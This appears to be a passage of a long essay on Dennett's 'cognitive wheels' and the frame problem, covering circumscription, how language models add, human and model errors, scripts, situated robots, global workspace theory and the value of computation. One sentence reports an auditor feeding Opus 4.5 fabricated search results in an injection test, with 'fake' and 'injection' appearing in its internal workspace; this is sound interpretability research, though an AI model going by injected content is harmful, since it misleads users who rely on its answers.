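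Dennett calls the concept vague and thinks it useful only as shorthand for difficulties that someone must still spell out. He compares the advice to beware of cognitive wheels to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. He gives no test of how unbiological a design has to be to count as one, and the bacteria show that biology can surprise people. Calling a design a cognitive wheel is therefore partly a prediction about what brain research will find.

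### Levels of description

Dennett says many critics of AI are convinced that any AI system must be "nothing but a gearbox of cognitive wheels". He allows that they could be right, but thinks their usual reason is a misunderstanding. We can describe a program at many levels, from everyday mental terms, such as remembering, expecting and jumping to conclusions, down through its procedures and code to the operations of the hardware. People who offer a program as a model of the mind claim only that it matches the brain at some fairly high level below the everyday description, which "merely sets the problem". They don't claim that it matches all the way down.

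Suppose people asked to name as many animals as they can tend to name several pets, pause, and then name several farm animals. A psychologist might write a program that stores animals in groups and moves to a new group when it runs out of names. The code would look nothing like a brain, but people might still recall animals by switching between groups, and the psychologist could test this by comparing the lengths of the pauses. Another program might produce the same lists by replaying recordings of what people had said, but it would match people only at the top level, in the lists it produced.

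A model of the second sort links a familiar description directly to machinery that explains nothing about people. Dennett makes a related complaint about philosophers, whom he compares to self-appointed experts on stage magic. These experts explain that the magician doesn't really saw the lady in half but only makes it appear that he does. When asked how he does that, they say it is not their department. An engineer who builds a machine that performs the trick has done more than these philosophers, but may not have discovered how the magician does it.

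### The charge against circumscription

Dennett suspected that all the proposals of the time for dealing with the frame problem had this fault. His main example was circumscription, in which a program assumes that nothing is abnormal beyond what its facts require. We can set out his argument in four steps:

1. A proposal explains how people handle the frame problem only if it matches them at some level below the everyday description.
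2. In everyday terms, a program that uses circumscription jumps to conclusions and ignores remote possibilities. People do this too, but everybody knew that already.
3. The procedures by which the program does it probably have no counterpart in the brain.
4. If so, nothing in the proposal is left that could explain how people do it.

Circumscription had looked like progress towards a realistic psychology because it addressed the human habit of assuming other things are equal until something shows they aren't. Dennett complains that it and its rivals described this habit in logic without suggesting how a brain might produce it.

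Step 3 is the weak point. Dennett supports it by saying that he finds such counterparts hard to imagine, and he concedes that readers may dismiss his suspicion as "mere autobiography". He had just warned against ruling out animal wheels by reasoning alone, and the same caution applies here. The Yale shooting problem provides better evidence. People conclude that Fred dies, but simple circumscription cannot derive this, so it can hardly be how they reach that conclusion. Repaired versions give the right answer, and Dennett's question is still open for them.

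The force of the charge also depends on what the researchers were trying to do. Dennett notes that some builders of deductive planners treated psychological realism as a bonus, not a goal. The objection that people don't think this way does not undermine their work.

### McCarthy's side of the argument

Dennett takes seriously one defence, which he credits to McCarthy. Formalising common-sense reasoning gives no direct knowledge of psychological processes, but it clarifies what any such process has to achieve, in a brain or in a machine. The Yale shooting problem is a good example. Researchers learned its lesson about minimising change from a logic that may well be a cognitive wheel, but the lesson applies to a person as much as to a program.

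Dennett worded this defence himself, and says only that he takes McCarthy to hold it. McCarthy doesn't discuss cognitive wheels in his notes on the essay, which are in a file dated 25 February 1985. After commenting on particular points, he writes that he agrees with "almost all the rest of the paper". This might include the charge against circumscription, but such a general remark is weak evidence that he accepted it.

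The two men held similar views on method. McCarthy wrote that a proper understanding of mind requires thinking about actual mechanisms, and he called the sawn lady the best example he had seen. He thought theorists need not spend much of their time writing programs, but must be clear whether they are proposing a mechanism or "merely describing a few characteristics of what one hopes is a mechanism". By this standard, the formula for circumscription is not a mechanism, because it defines which conclusions are acceptable but not how to compute them.

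McCarthy disagreed with Dennett on other matters. He considered the narrow frame problem "essentially solved" by formalising non-monotonic reasoning, but the Yale shooting problem soon made that judgement look premature. Dennett had called reasoning with "other things being equal" a distinctively human style of thought, and McCarthy answered that it is no more distinctively human than logic is. If he is right, a formal account of such reasoning can succeed without imitating people.

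McCarthy also distinguished redesigning a robot from telling it a fact. A designer who improves a robot has to know how it works, but someone who tells it that the boat leaks needs to know very little about its workings. This is a practical reason to build machines that accept facts as sentences, whether or not brains store them that way.

### What "the cognitive wheel problem" might mean

The phrase "the cognitive wheel problem" has no settled definition, and Dennett did not use it. It may refer to the frame problem itself, a problem about explaining minds, or a problem about predicting machines.

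"Cognitive wheel" is sometimes used loosely as a name for the frame problem, probably in part because the essay's full title is *Cognitive Wheels: The Frame Problem of AI*. In their handbook entry *The Frame Problem*, Kuilman and Siebert cite the essay for the frame problem and don't mention wheels, so a reader could easily think the two terms mean the same thing. But the frame problem is a difficulty in getting a machine to work, while a cognitive wheel is a kind of design, which may work perfectly.

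The problem of explanation, Dennett's own concern, is that a machine's success at a task doesn't show how minds do it. In *The paradox of autonomy*, the cognitive scientist Alexander Riegler (2008) shows that behaviour reveals little about what produces it. He imagines a box with four possible inputs, four internal states and four possible outputs. Each of the 16 combinations of input and internal state could lead to any of the four outputs, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4 billion, possible boxes. An observer who sees only the inputs and outputs would have to find the right one among them.

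Even very accurate predictions of human behaviour leave this problem open. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) calls large language models (LLMs) "arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available". But a model can predict what people will do without doing it their way, just as a tide table predicts high water without any account of the Moon. *Representation in large language models* (2025) says that a perfect model of cognition would replicate the processes of thought as well as their results. It adds that if mental processes are defined by what they do, a system that replicated them would have them.

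The problem of prediction is that when a machine succeeds as a person would, the people who rely on it may wrongly expect it to fail as a person would. Dennett noticed that programs built on stereotyped situations blunder like insects when a situation doesn't fit the stereotype, but he counted this against them as models of people and drew no lesson for their users.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the clearest argument about prediction. It argues that a test designed for people is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways as people do. Suppose that ten yes-or-no questions cover everything there is to know about some concept. Of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer them, only one is entirely right. Suppose also that people misunderstand the concept in just three ways, each of which leads to a wrong answer to question 1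 or question 2. An examiner can then ask a person only those two questions, because anyone who gets both right must understand the concept.

A machine that can go wrong in any way might answer both questions correctly and still make mistakes on the other eight. Those eight answers can be right or wrong in 256 combinations, and 255 of them contain an error. The paper calls this false appearance of understanding a "potemkin", and reports high rates of it in tests on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. Newer models may do better, but whatever the rates, the argument applies to any exam whose designers chose the questions with human mistakes in mind.

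Riegler made an earlier version of this argument in 2008. He thought that the cognition of artificial systems would remain alien to people, but that people would still interpret it in human terms because they had no other way to cope with its complexity. He also predicted that people would become unable to instruct highly autonomous machines. That prediction looks too strong now that language models follow requests in plain English, although their fluency also makes it easier to mistake them for something human. *Talking about Large Language Models* calls it a serious mistake to apply our intuitions about one another without reflection to systems that work so differently.

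### How language models add

Language models are plainly unbiological at the lowest levels. They run on computer chips and learn from orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. By Dennett's reasoning, these differences matter little, since a program that modelled the mind well would share them. The important question is whether a model's methods resemble human ones at some intermediate level.

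Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized language models add two numbers below 100. The models represent each number as a position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a kind of helix. A circle with period T works like a clock face with T marks, so a number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T. To add two numbers, the models combine their positions as if turning the hands of the clock.

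The table works through 36 + 47 in this way, dropping a full turn wherever the total passes 360°.

| Marks on the dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 47 | Combined angle | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° | it is 3 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 252° | 108° | it ends in 3 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 169.2° | 298.8° | it is 83, or 83 more than a multiple of 100 |

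On the dial with 100 marks, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 83 into 82. The smaller dials presumably help prevent this, because the same two numbers are far apart on them. The procedure has no step that corresponds to carrying the one.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the steps through one of the models, GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Parts of the model, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the place where the answer will appear. The model combines them into a helix for the sum mainly in layers 14 to 18, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into a choice of number.

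A pattern inside a model might have no influence on its answer, so they also tested whether the helix did. They ran GPT-J on one sum, such as 36 + 47, and recorded its internal state at the first number. They then gave it a sum with a different first number, replaced the state there with a helix fitted to the recorded one, and measured how far the model moved back towards the original answer, 83. Across 100 pairs of sums, inserting the recorded state itself moved the model by an average of 8.34 points on the scale it uses to score candidate answers. The helix moved it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose statistical summary and 3.09 for a fitted curve without circles. The helix therefore contains most of what the model uses for addition.

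This is strong evidence of a method unlike the one children learn at school. It is weaker evidence of a cognitive wheel, because people use the school method consciously, while Dennett's comparison is with unconscious processes, and the experiment did not study brains. The experiment also leaves some arithmetic unexplained, since the helix did worse than the statistical summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5. Larger models that write out their working may use a column method on the page, but Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the validity of such written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right.

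An unfamiliar method can also be good. Llama 3.1, another of the three models, got 98% of the sums right. *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent merely because it differs from ours is a bias. Dennett's definition is compatible with this, because it allows a cognitive wheel to be as elegant as a real wheel.

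### Logic and plausibility

Research on logical reasoning, however, has found similarities between language models and people. Many people accept invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable. One such argument is that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The same reasoning would make cats flowers, since they also need water. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models. The models also tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer.

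A similar bias could have different causes in people and in machines. But Millière and Buckner also cite work by Kim and colleagues suggesting that a model can form a general circuit that handles such arguments regardless of their content, and that world knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it. This resembles a common account of the human bias, in which familiar associations interfere with a general rule. If both accounts are right, people and models match at a level below the everyday description, as Dennett said was possible. The match is still loose, because the human account is a psychological theory and no one has traced the circuit in a brain.

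Language models are therefore probably not cognitive wheels in every respect. The same model may add numbers by a method no teacher would recognise and make a mistake about roses for much the same reason a person would.

### Comparing the mistakes

Knowing where a system fails is more useful for predicting its behavior than knowing how it works. A system that works nothing like a human mind would be easy to predict if it failed where people fail, and two systems that work in similar ways could still fail in different places.

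*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a close match between people and models on everyday problems of cause and effect. Changing one word in a problem can reverse the right answer, and the same changes led both people and models to make errors. In one problem the soup should get colder, but neither people nor models tended to say so. Success on one problem did not guarantee success on another that seemed to need the same knowledge. The models also closely matched one another in which problems they got wrong. People's accuracy was fairly low, which might suggest inattention or guessing, though random guesses would not by themselves produce shared errors on particular problems. Models might also have learned some human mistakes from their training text, which would weaken the case for a shared mechanism without making the mistakes any less predictable.

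Conversation gives a different result. *PILAPS* (2026) tests whether models understand what speakers mean when it differs from what they literally say, in English and Chinese. In extended dialogues in both languages, literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's for humour, irony and remarks that depend on the unspoken rules of conversation. Among the eight models' errors about irony, 54% were literal readings in English and 76% in Chinese. These figures are shares of errors, not error rates, so a model could misread irony less often than a person and still do so in a less human way.

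How human a model's errors look also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted wrong answers into categories on 56 tasks where both people and models had made mistakes. The models' errors fell into these categories in human-like proportions, but order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models than in people. *CogBattery* (2026), which gives models tasks from experimental psychology, likewise warns that "shared directions hide different errors". A model may look human because it does worse in the same conditions as people, while giving different wrong answers.

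*CogBattery* also compared how well people and models can tell when they are right. The models' stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well than people's confidence did. When offered a bet on their own answers, most models always chose the same stake. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers did about as well as human confidence, but someone chatting with a model normally sees only the words. A manager who has learned to trust colleagues when they sound sure would do worse applying that habit to these models.

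## Proposals for how an agent could pick out what matters

An agent has to pick out the facts that matter before it acts. R1D1 tried to do this by deduction and ran out of time. Other designs save time by storing what usually matters in each kind of situation, responding directly to the surroundings, letting many small processes compete for attention, or giving the agent something to care about.

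### Stored stereotypes

Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* defines a frame as a stored description of a typical situation, with slots for the details that vary. These frames are unrelated to frame axioms. A frame for a child's birthday party has slots for the present, the games and the cake. Each slot has a default value, which the program uses until it receives different information. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed a similar structure, the script, for sequences of events. In their best-known example, a customer enters a restaurant, orders, eats, pays and leaves.

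A program that uses scripts takes a few cues, such as the words "restaurant" and "waiter", and retrieves the matching script, which then determines what the program considers. If the program is told that John went to a restaurant, ordered lobster, paid and left, it can answer that he ate lobster, although nobody mentioned eating. It ignores the colour of the walls because the script has no slot for it. A script for moving wagons could have saved R1 if it had a slot for whatever else was on the wagon.

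Selection is quick because the designer has already done most of it. Dennett objects to this in *Cognitive Wheels*, describing scripts and frames as attempts to solve an agent's frame problems in advance. He grants that a good stock of them would give an agent useful habits of attention and make it alert to departures from the normal. But these programs usually can't recover when the world departs from the stereotype in a way the designer did not foresee. If the waiter collapses halfway through the meal, the program still proceeds toward the bill. The designer can add branches for collapsing waiters and kitchen fires, but the program learns nothing from them. People rely on stereotypes too, but Dennett thinks they have a deeper understanding to fall back on.

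The agent also needs to retrieve the right script. Wheeler (2008) argues in *Cognition in Context* that choosing a script requires a judgement of relevance, which leads back to Dreyfus's regress of contexts. He adds a dilemma from the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson. If the agent retrieves each script and then checks whether it is relevant, it does what R2D1 did. If it has to judge a script's relevance before retrieving it, it has nothing to base the judgement on.

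The dilemma is weaker when there are few scripts and each has distinctive cues, since an index can then link cues to scripts. According to Wheeler, many theorists think most AI research has avoided the frame problem by working in restricted worlds with few contexts.

### Robots without a stored description

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building robots that kept no central description of their surroundings, an approach that became known as situated robotics. He built their control systems in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer moved it away from anything close, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but no layer planned by deducing consequences.

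A robot like this has no stored facts to revise after it acts. If somebody moves a chair, the robot's sensors register the chair in its new place. Brooks's slogan was "the world is its own best model". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logical frame problem does not come up in the daily work of researchers in situated robotics.

Robots can achieve a surprising amount this way. *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (Dennett, 1995) describes a video that the roboticist Maja Mataric showed of her robots travelling through the lab as a group. She remarked, "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing." The robots did not need to represent the flock to form one. Dennett was enthusiastic about this research but warned that accurately representing one's own activities can sometimes bring huge gains in competence.

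Dreyfus had philosophical reasons to welcome robots without stored descriptions. He drew on Martin Heidegger, who held that people ordinarily encounter things as equipment for their tasks. In Wheeler's example, a driver with a puncture encounters the tyre as the thing that has interrupted the journey, rather than as a lump of rubber of a certain mass. For Dreyfus, a skill is a readiness to deal with what normally turns up in a kind of situation. On this view, skilled people are already involved in a situation where some things stand out, so they don't start with neutral facts and work out which ones matter.

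This view also explains why a stored description of a context might be impossible to complete. Wheeler's computer is connected with his office, the paper he is writing and his academic career. It is also connected with computer games, which he argues about with his son, and those arguments are connected with being a good parent and taking the boy to football training. A designer who tried to list everything that gives the computer its significance would have no obvious place to stop.

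Dreyfus's proposal convincingly describes how skilled action feels, but an engineer needs to know what produces the feeling. Wheeler likewise calls the proposal incomplete until somebody explains how a machine could work this way.

Brooks's robots do not explain how an agent could pick out what matters. Dreyfus complained that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond to fixed features of their surroundings and not to context. A robot that turns away from anything close will treat a wall and a bomb alike. Its designers could add a bomb detector and a layer that responds to it, but then they would have decided for the robot that bombs matter.

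Dreyfus found a more promising model in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells. The pattern for a given smell depended on what the smell meant to the rabbit, and when the rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for the old ones changed too. Past experience had therefore changed how the animal responded, without any sign that it looked up a stored fact. But an account of how a rabbit recognises the smell of food is still far from explaining how a person remembers to bring a gift to dinner.

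Wheeler divides the frame problem in two. The intra-context problem is how a machine can act flexibly and appropriately within one context. The inter-context problem is how it can do so when new contexts keep arising and nobody can say how many there will be.

For the intra-context problem, he proposes special-purpose mechanisms that fit a particular setting. Barbara Webb's robot cricket is an example. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards the male's song, and Webb's robot implemented a simple theory of how she does it. The cricket's ears and the tube that connects them usefully indicate direction only for sounds close to the pitch of the song, and she turns towards the side that responds more strongly. Because the mechanism responds properly to little else, she does not have to sort the song from other sounds and then decide that it is relevant.

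For the inter-context problem, Wheeler looks to systems whose parts continuously influence one another, so that no part has a fixed function. He calls this continuous reciprocal causation. Philip Husbands and colleagues at the University of Sussex built artificial neural networks called GasNets, which have something like this property. Their simulated neurons send signals along connections and also release simulated gases, which spread and change how nearby neurons respond. The same network can therefore behave differently at different times.

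This is a plausible way for a machine to reorganise itself, but the machine may still do so at the wrong time or in the wrong way. The cricket's mechanism fits its setting because evolution shaped it over many generations. Evolution has not prepared an agent for a truly new context, so Wheeler still needs to explain why the agent's new organisation would suit that context.

Dreyfus objected to Wheeler's account for another reason, which was that it allows that the special-purpose mechanisms may use internal representations. He thought this brought back the picture of the mind that had caused the frame problem. For an engineer, whether the mechanisms use representations matters less than whether the robot copes when its circumstances change.

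### Specialists that compete to broadcast

Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, blame the robots' failure on their serial design. Dennett's robots use one central process that goes through a long list of possibilities. Shanahan and Baars propose to divide the work among many processes that run at the same time, following a theory of consciousness that Baars had developed in the 1980s. In global workspace theory, selection works as follows:

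1. Many specialist processes run in parallel, each looking out for one kind of thing.
2. Those that find something compete for access to a shared workspace.
3. The workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the specialists.
4. The specialists respond to the broadcast, and the competition starts again.

Shanahan and Baars suggest that the specialists could compete by each scoring its own relevance, with the highest score winning. They illustrate the idea with an inkblot that looks like an elephant. A central process would have to check whether the blot was a face, then whether it was a butterfly, and so on. In a workspace design, a specialist that constantly checks for elephant shapes responds as soon as one appears.

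If one process needs 1,000 seconds to check everything the agent knows, a million specialists working at the same speed could share the job and finish in a thousandth of a second. They would still need about 16 years to check every pair of facts, but the broadcast makes this unnecessary. In each round, they compare their facts only with the one item in the workspace, which again takes a thousandth of a second.

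Broadcasting also helps with Gryz's example of the frozen bomb, in which the robot could not discover that the temperature mattered by looking up the words in its plan. Suppose the workspace broadcasts the plan to pull out the wagon. A specialist process for objects that rest on other objects infers that the bomb will come too. Once the workspace broadcasts this, a specialist process for temperature can infer that the bomb will not go off at −100 °C, so no process has to identify the temperature as relevant from the start.

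Shanahan and Baars test their proposal on analogy, since a useful comparison can come from any subject a person knows about. They examine several computer models of how people retrieve analogies from memory. In one model, ARCS, the worst-case number of steps on a serial machine grows with n²m⁴, where n is the number of stored situations and m is the number of statements in the largest one. Ten times as many stored situations could take a hundred times as long. They concede that ARCS gives their argument only modest support, because the frame problem concerns very large values of n. Another model, MAC/FAC, runs a quick, crude comparison on everything in memory and then compares the best few candidates carefully. It is faster than ARCS, and its comparisons can run in parallel, but the crude stage may discard the analogy that the agent needs.

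The blog Conscious Entities raised a stronger objection in 2010. The agent now needs an indefinitely large number of specialists instead of an indefinitely long time, and many of them will be sending signals all the time. The specialist that has detected the bomb has to compete with one that has detected that the wheels will turn fewer times than the room has walls. If the workspace should admit only the relevant signals, something still has to determine which signals are relevant.

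The design makes each judgement simpler, since an elephant detector needs to recognise only elephants. But the scores must be comparable, and they must change with the task. A specialist in wheels should score lower than the specialist in bombs when the robot is saving its battery, and higher when the robot is measuring how far the wagon has rolled. Shanahan and Baars do not explain how the specialists would arrive at the right scores. An agent might learn them, but their accuracy would be limited by its experience of similar tasks.

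### A workspace in a language model

Research at Anthropic shows that something like a workspace can develop through training, without anyone designing it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) examines the inner workings of several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. These models split text into short pieces called tokens and process them through a series of layers. At each token and layer, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers.

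Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the part of this state that contains concepts the model could put into words. They calculated how a small change in the state at one layer affects the state at the last layer, from which the model chooses its words:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the state at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the state at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much the last-layer state changes when the state at layer ℓ does. The average covers a thousand prompts, so J reflects what a state generally disposes the model to say, not its effect in one text. The researchers used J to assign each token in the model's vocabulary a direction in the internal state. The J-space is their name for the set of states that can be built by combining a few of these directions. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation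 in the model's internal state.

The task influences what enters the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When it only had to continue the passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number words appeared there at 20 places in the text, and the model answered 46. The researchers then replaced every number in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding number in the sixties. The model's answer changed to 65, but the same replacement did not affect where it broke its lines.

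In this case the question specifies which fact is needed, but other prompts require the model to supply a missing concept. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to infer the unnamed animal, a spider. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. When an auditor gave another model, Opus 4.5, fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared in its J-space although nobody had asked whether the results were genuine.

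The J-space also has a limited capacity. As the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. Removing the strongest contents of the J-space brought the model's accuracy on two-step questions close to zero in the most severe version of the test, but hardly affected simple tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative.

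These results are good evidence that a trained network can use a small, changing selection of what it represents for a task. They do not explain how the network makes that selection, and Gurnee and colleagues state that they have not identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They also do not claim that the model contains separate specialists competing for entry, the part of global workspace theory that Shanahan and Baars rely on to solve the relevance problem.

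Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's account of the brain, to comment on the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they call the finding a landmark but say that competitive, all-or-none entry has not yet been fully demonstrated. In the brain, a stimulus strong enough to reach awareness sets off a sudden burst of widespread activity, while a slightly weaker one fades.

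Gurnee and colleagues later added an experiment that comes closer to this. They gave the model a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …". In the early layers, the internal state reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through, it settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also note an added test in which the model did moderately worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind, as one would expect if the two tasks shared a limited resource.

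Both experiments show that contents interfere with each other, but neither shows that the more relevant one prevails. Which country prevailed depended on the proportions of the blend and on the surrounding sentence, which gave no reason to prefer either country. A better test would make a striking but useless fact compete with a dull one that the task depends on.

### Values and emotions as filters

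Specialists that score their own relevance need a standard to score it against. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces this standard in living things to survival, growth and reproduction. Natural selection eliminates animals that make fatal choices, but the survivors have inherited mechanisms that help them avoid such choices. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, without having to find out whether the berry is poisonous. Heylighen calls these mechanisms vicarious selectors, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because they stand in for natural selection by rejecting a bad choice before it kills the animal.

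On this view, an animal never has to consider all the facts about its surroundings. Thirst makes water important, and the taste of a berry determines what the animal does with it. This explains how an animal with very little knowledge or time can attend to the right things, at least in surroundings like those its ancestors lived in.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave emotions a similar role in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He proposed that experience attaches bodily feelings to the likely outcomes of a choice, so that people drop many bad options before they start to reason. One of his patients had damage to the front of the brain that had dulled such feelings but left his intelligence intact. When he was offered two dates for an appointment, he spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. Damasio then suggested the second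 date, and the patient agreed.

The patient sounds a lot like R1D1. But he had earlier driven safely over an icy road where another driver panicked, braked and skidded. Having less emotion helped him there, because fear would have led him to the wrong action.

The philosopher Madeleine Ransom develops an objection of this kind in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* (2016). Using Wheeler's distinction, she accepts that emotions plausibly help people within a context. But she argues that they do not solve the problem of moving between contexts, because which emotion is appropriate depends on the context. Fear of a bear is useful in a forest but not at a zoo. A person who feels it only in the forest must already have recognized which context they are in, and the fear can't explain how they did so.

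R1 illustrates another limit, because it already had the goal of saving its battery. A fear of bombs might have kept its attention on the bomb while it planned, but R1 would still have needed to work out that the bomb would move with the wagon. In Gryz's frozen room, the same fear would have kept R1 from a safe plan.

Heylighen argues that an intelligence without values would face too many possibilities to evaluate, and that language models avoid this problem because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence is independent of its values.

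His argument gives a good reason to think that an agent needs some way to narrow its search, but not that the filter must reflect human values. A chess program has no ethics, yet it ignores most possible lines of play by estimating which positions favour it. Heylighen thinks that no real intelligence could work like Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, because nobody could compute the value of every outcome. But the machine could avoid computing them all by attending to wire and factories and ignoring poetry, much as a thirsty animal attends to water. This filter would serve the machine's goal without making that goal any better for people.

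## Deciding when to stop thinking

An agent that ignores most of what it knows must still decide when it has considered enough of the rest. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", because Hamlet keeps deliberating when he should act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor regarded the frame problem as Hamlet's problem from an engineer's point of view. R1 stops reasoning one inference too soon, and R2D1 is still sorting implications when the bomb goes off.

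Dennett (2024), in *Cesta k inteligencii*, the Slovak translation of a 1984 talk, uses the same name for the basic difficulty of designing an agent that must act in real time. However much such an agent knows, it could always gather more information or think for longer. To act in time, it must settle for less than ideal work, so its designers must build it from the start to overlook most of the available information.

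### Counting the cost of thought

In classical decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory does not account for the time the agent needs to work this out. Russell and Subramanian therefore argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. AI researchers had mostly aimed for a weaker standard, that a program eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began. A chess program that meets this standard picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. R1D1 would also have met it if there had been enough time before the bomb exploded.

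The economist Herbert Simon proposed studying bounded rationality, or how to decide well with limited time and powers of deliberation. His agents set an aspiration level and stop at the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above a certain price without waiting for other offers. The rule takes little computation to follow, but somebody has to choose the level. Russell and Subramanian note that researchers could calculate the best level for certain problems, but that this work produced no general method for designing agents.

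In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that an agent should maximise its expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later applied this idea to single steps of thought. A further thought is worth having only if its expected improvement to the decision exceeds its cost. For a computation c, the simplest version of the rule is:

VOC(c) = E[value of the best action after c] − value of the best action now − cost of c

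VOC is the value of computation, and E is the average over the possible results of c. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) also includes the benefits and costs of any computations that follow c. Stopping has a value of 0, so the agent stops thinking and acts when no computation has a higher value.

### Pricing a check on the wagon

Suppose R1 has not worked out whether the bomb is on the wagon and puts the chance at 0.1. The battery is worth 100, losing the robot costs 1,000, and a check costs 2. The check could be a search of the robot's own memory, since in Dennett's story the fact is already there. R1 has three options:

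- Pull the wagon out without checking: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10.
- Stay put: 0.
- Check first, and pull the wagon out only if the bomb is not on it: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 2 = 88.

If R1 could not check, it would stay put. The check raises the expected value of its decision from 0 to 90. Subtracting 2 for the check itself gives a value of computation of 88. R1 could also check the colour of the walls. If the colour has nothing to do with the bomb, R1 would stay put whatever it found, so the value of this check is 0 − 2 = −2.

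The value of checking for the bomb depends on how likely it is to be on the wagon.

| Chance that the bomb is on the wagon | Best choice without checking | Its value | Value of checking first | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | pull | 98.9 | 97.9 | −1 |
| 0.01 | pull | 89 | 97 | 8 |
| 0.1 | stay put | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| 0.99 | stay put | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The check is worth making only when the chance lies between 0.002 and 0.98. At 0.001, R1 should pull the wagon out without looking, even though about one such robot in a thousand will then destroy itself by a mistake it could have avoided. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts this consequence. Agents with bounded rationality sometimes jump to conclusions too early, as people do.

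The simple formula can also give the wrong answer because it values each thought as if it were the last. Suppose the room contains two bombs, each with an even chance of being on the wagon. If R1 checks one and finds it elsewhere, the other still has an even chance of being on the wagon, so pulling is worth 50 − 500 = −450. R1 would stay put whatever a single check revealed, so each check on its own is worth −2. But if R1 checks the second bomb whenever the first is elsewhere, it has a 0.25 chance of finding both elsewhere and being able to save the battery. That chance is worth 25, and subtracting an average of 3 for the checks makes the plan worth 22.

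*Selecting Computations* (2012) calls this one-step rule myopic and notes that it tends to stop too early, since changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. The paper also proves that whenever the rule calls for another computation, the best possible policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. The best policy is also certain to stop eventually, because an agent that expected to think for ever would expect an infinite loss of utility.

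*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) describes a search as a series of choices between running another computation and stopping, where each choice can depend on the record of past computations. The designer can penalize each computation, give the agent a fixed budget, or let it stop only when its record certifies the answer. R1D1 resembles the last kind of agent because it won't act until it has deduced the consequences of its plan, however little the remaining ones matter.

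*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* applied the expected value of computation in a high-stakes area of medicine. The paper's program used incomplete information about how well its methods performed to control how much effort it spent on a problem before acting.

### The cost of pricing

R1's task was easy in the example because the bomb was already named. A real agent would have to think of the check before it could evaluate whether to make it, and it knows a vast number of facts that it could check. If evaluating one check lowers the payoff by 0.001, evaluating a million lowers it by 1,000, as much as losing the robot, and the best check in the example adds only 88. The agent must also estimate how likely each result is to change its decision, which already requires judging whether the fact is relevant.

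This is in effect Fodor's reply to the appeal to bounded rationality. An agent's limited resources justify limiting what it considers, but they do not determine where the limit should be. The reply is sound when applied to the formula, which defines a worthwhile thought but gives no method for finding one.

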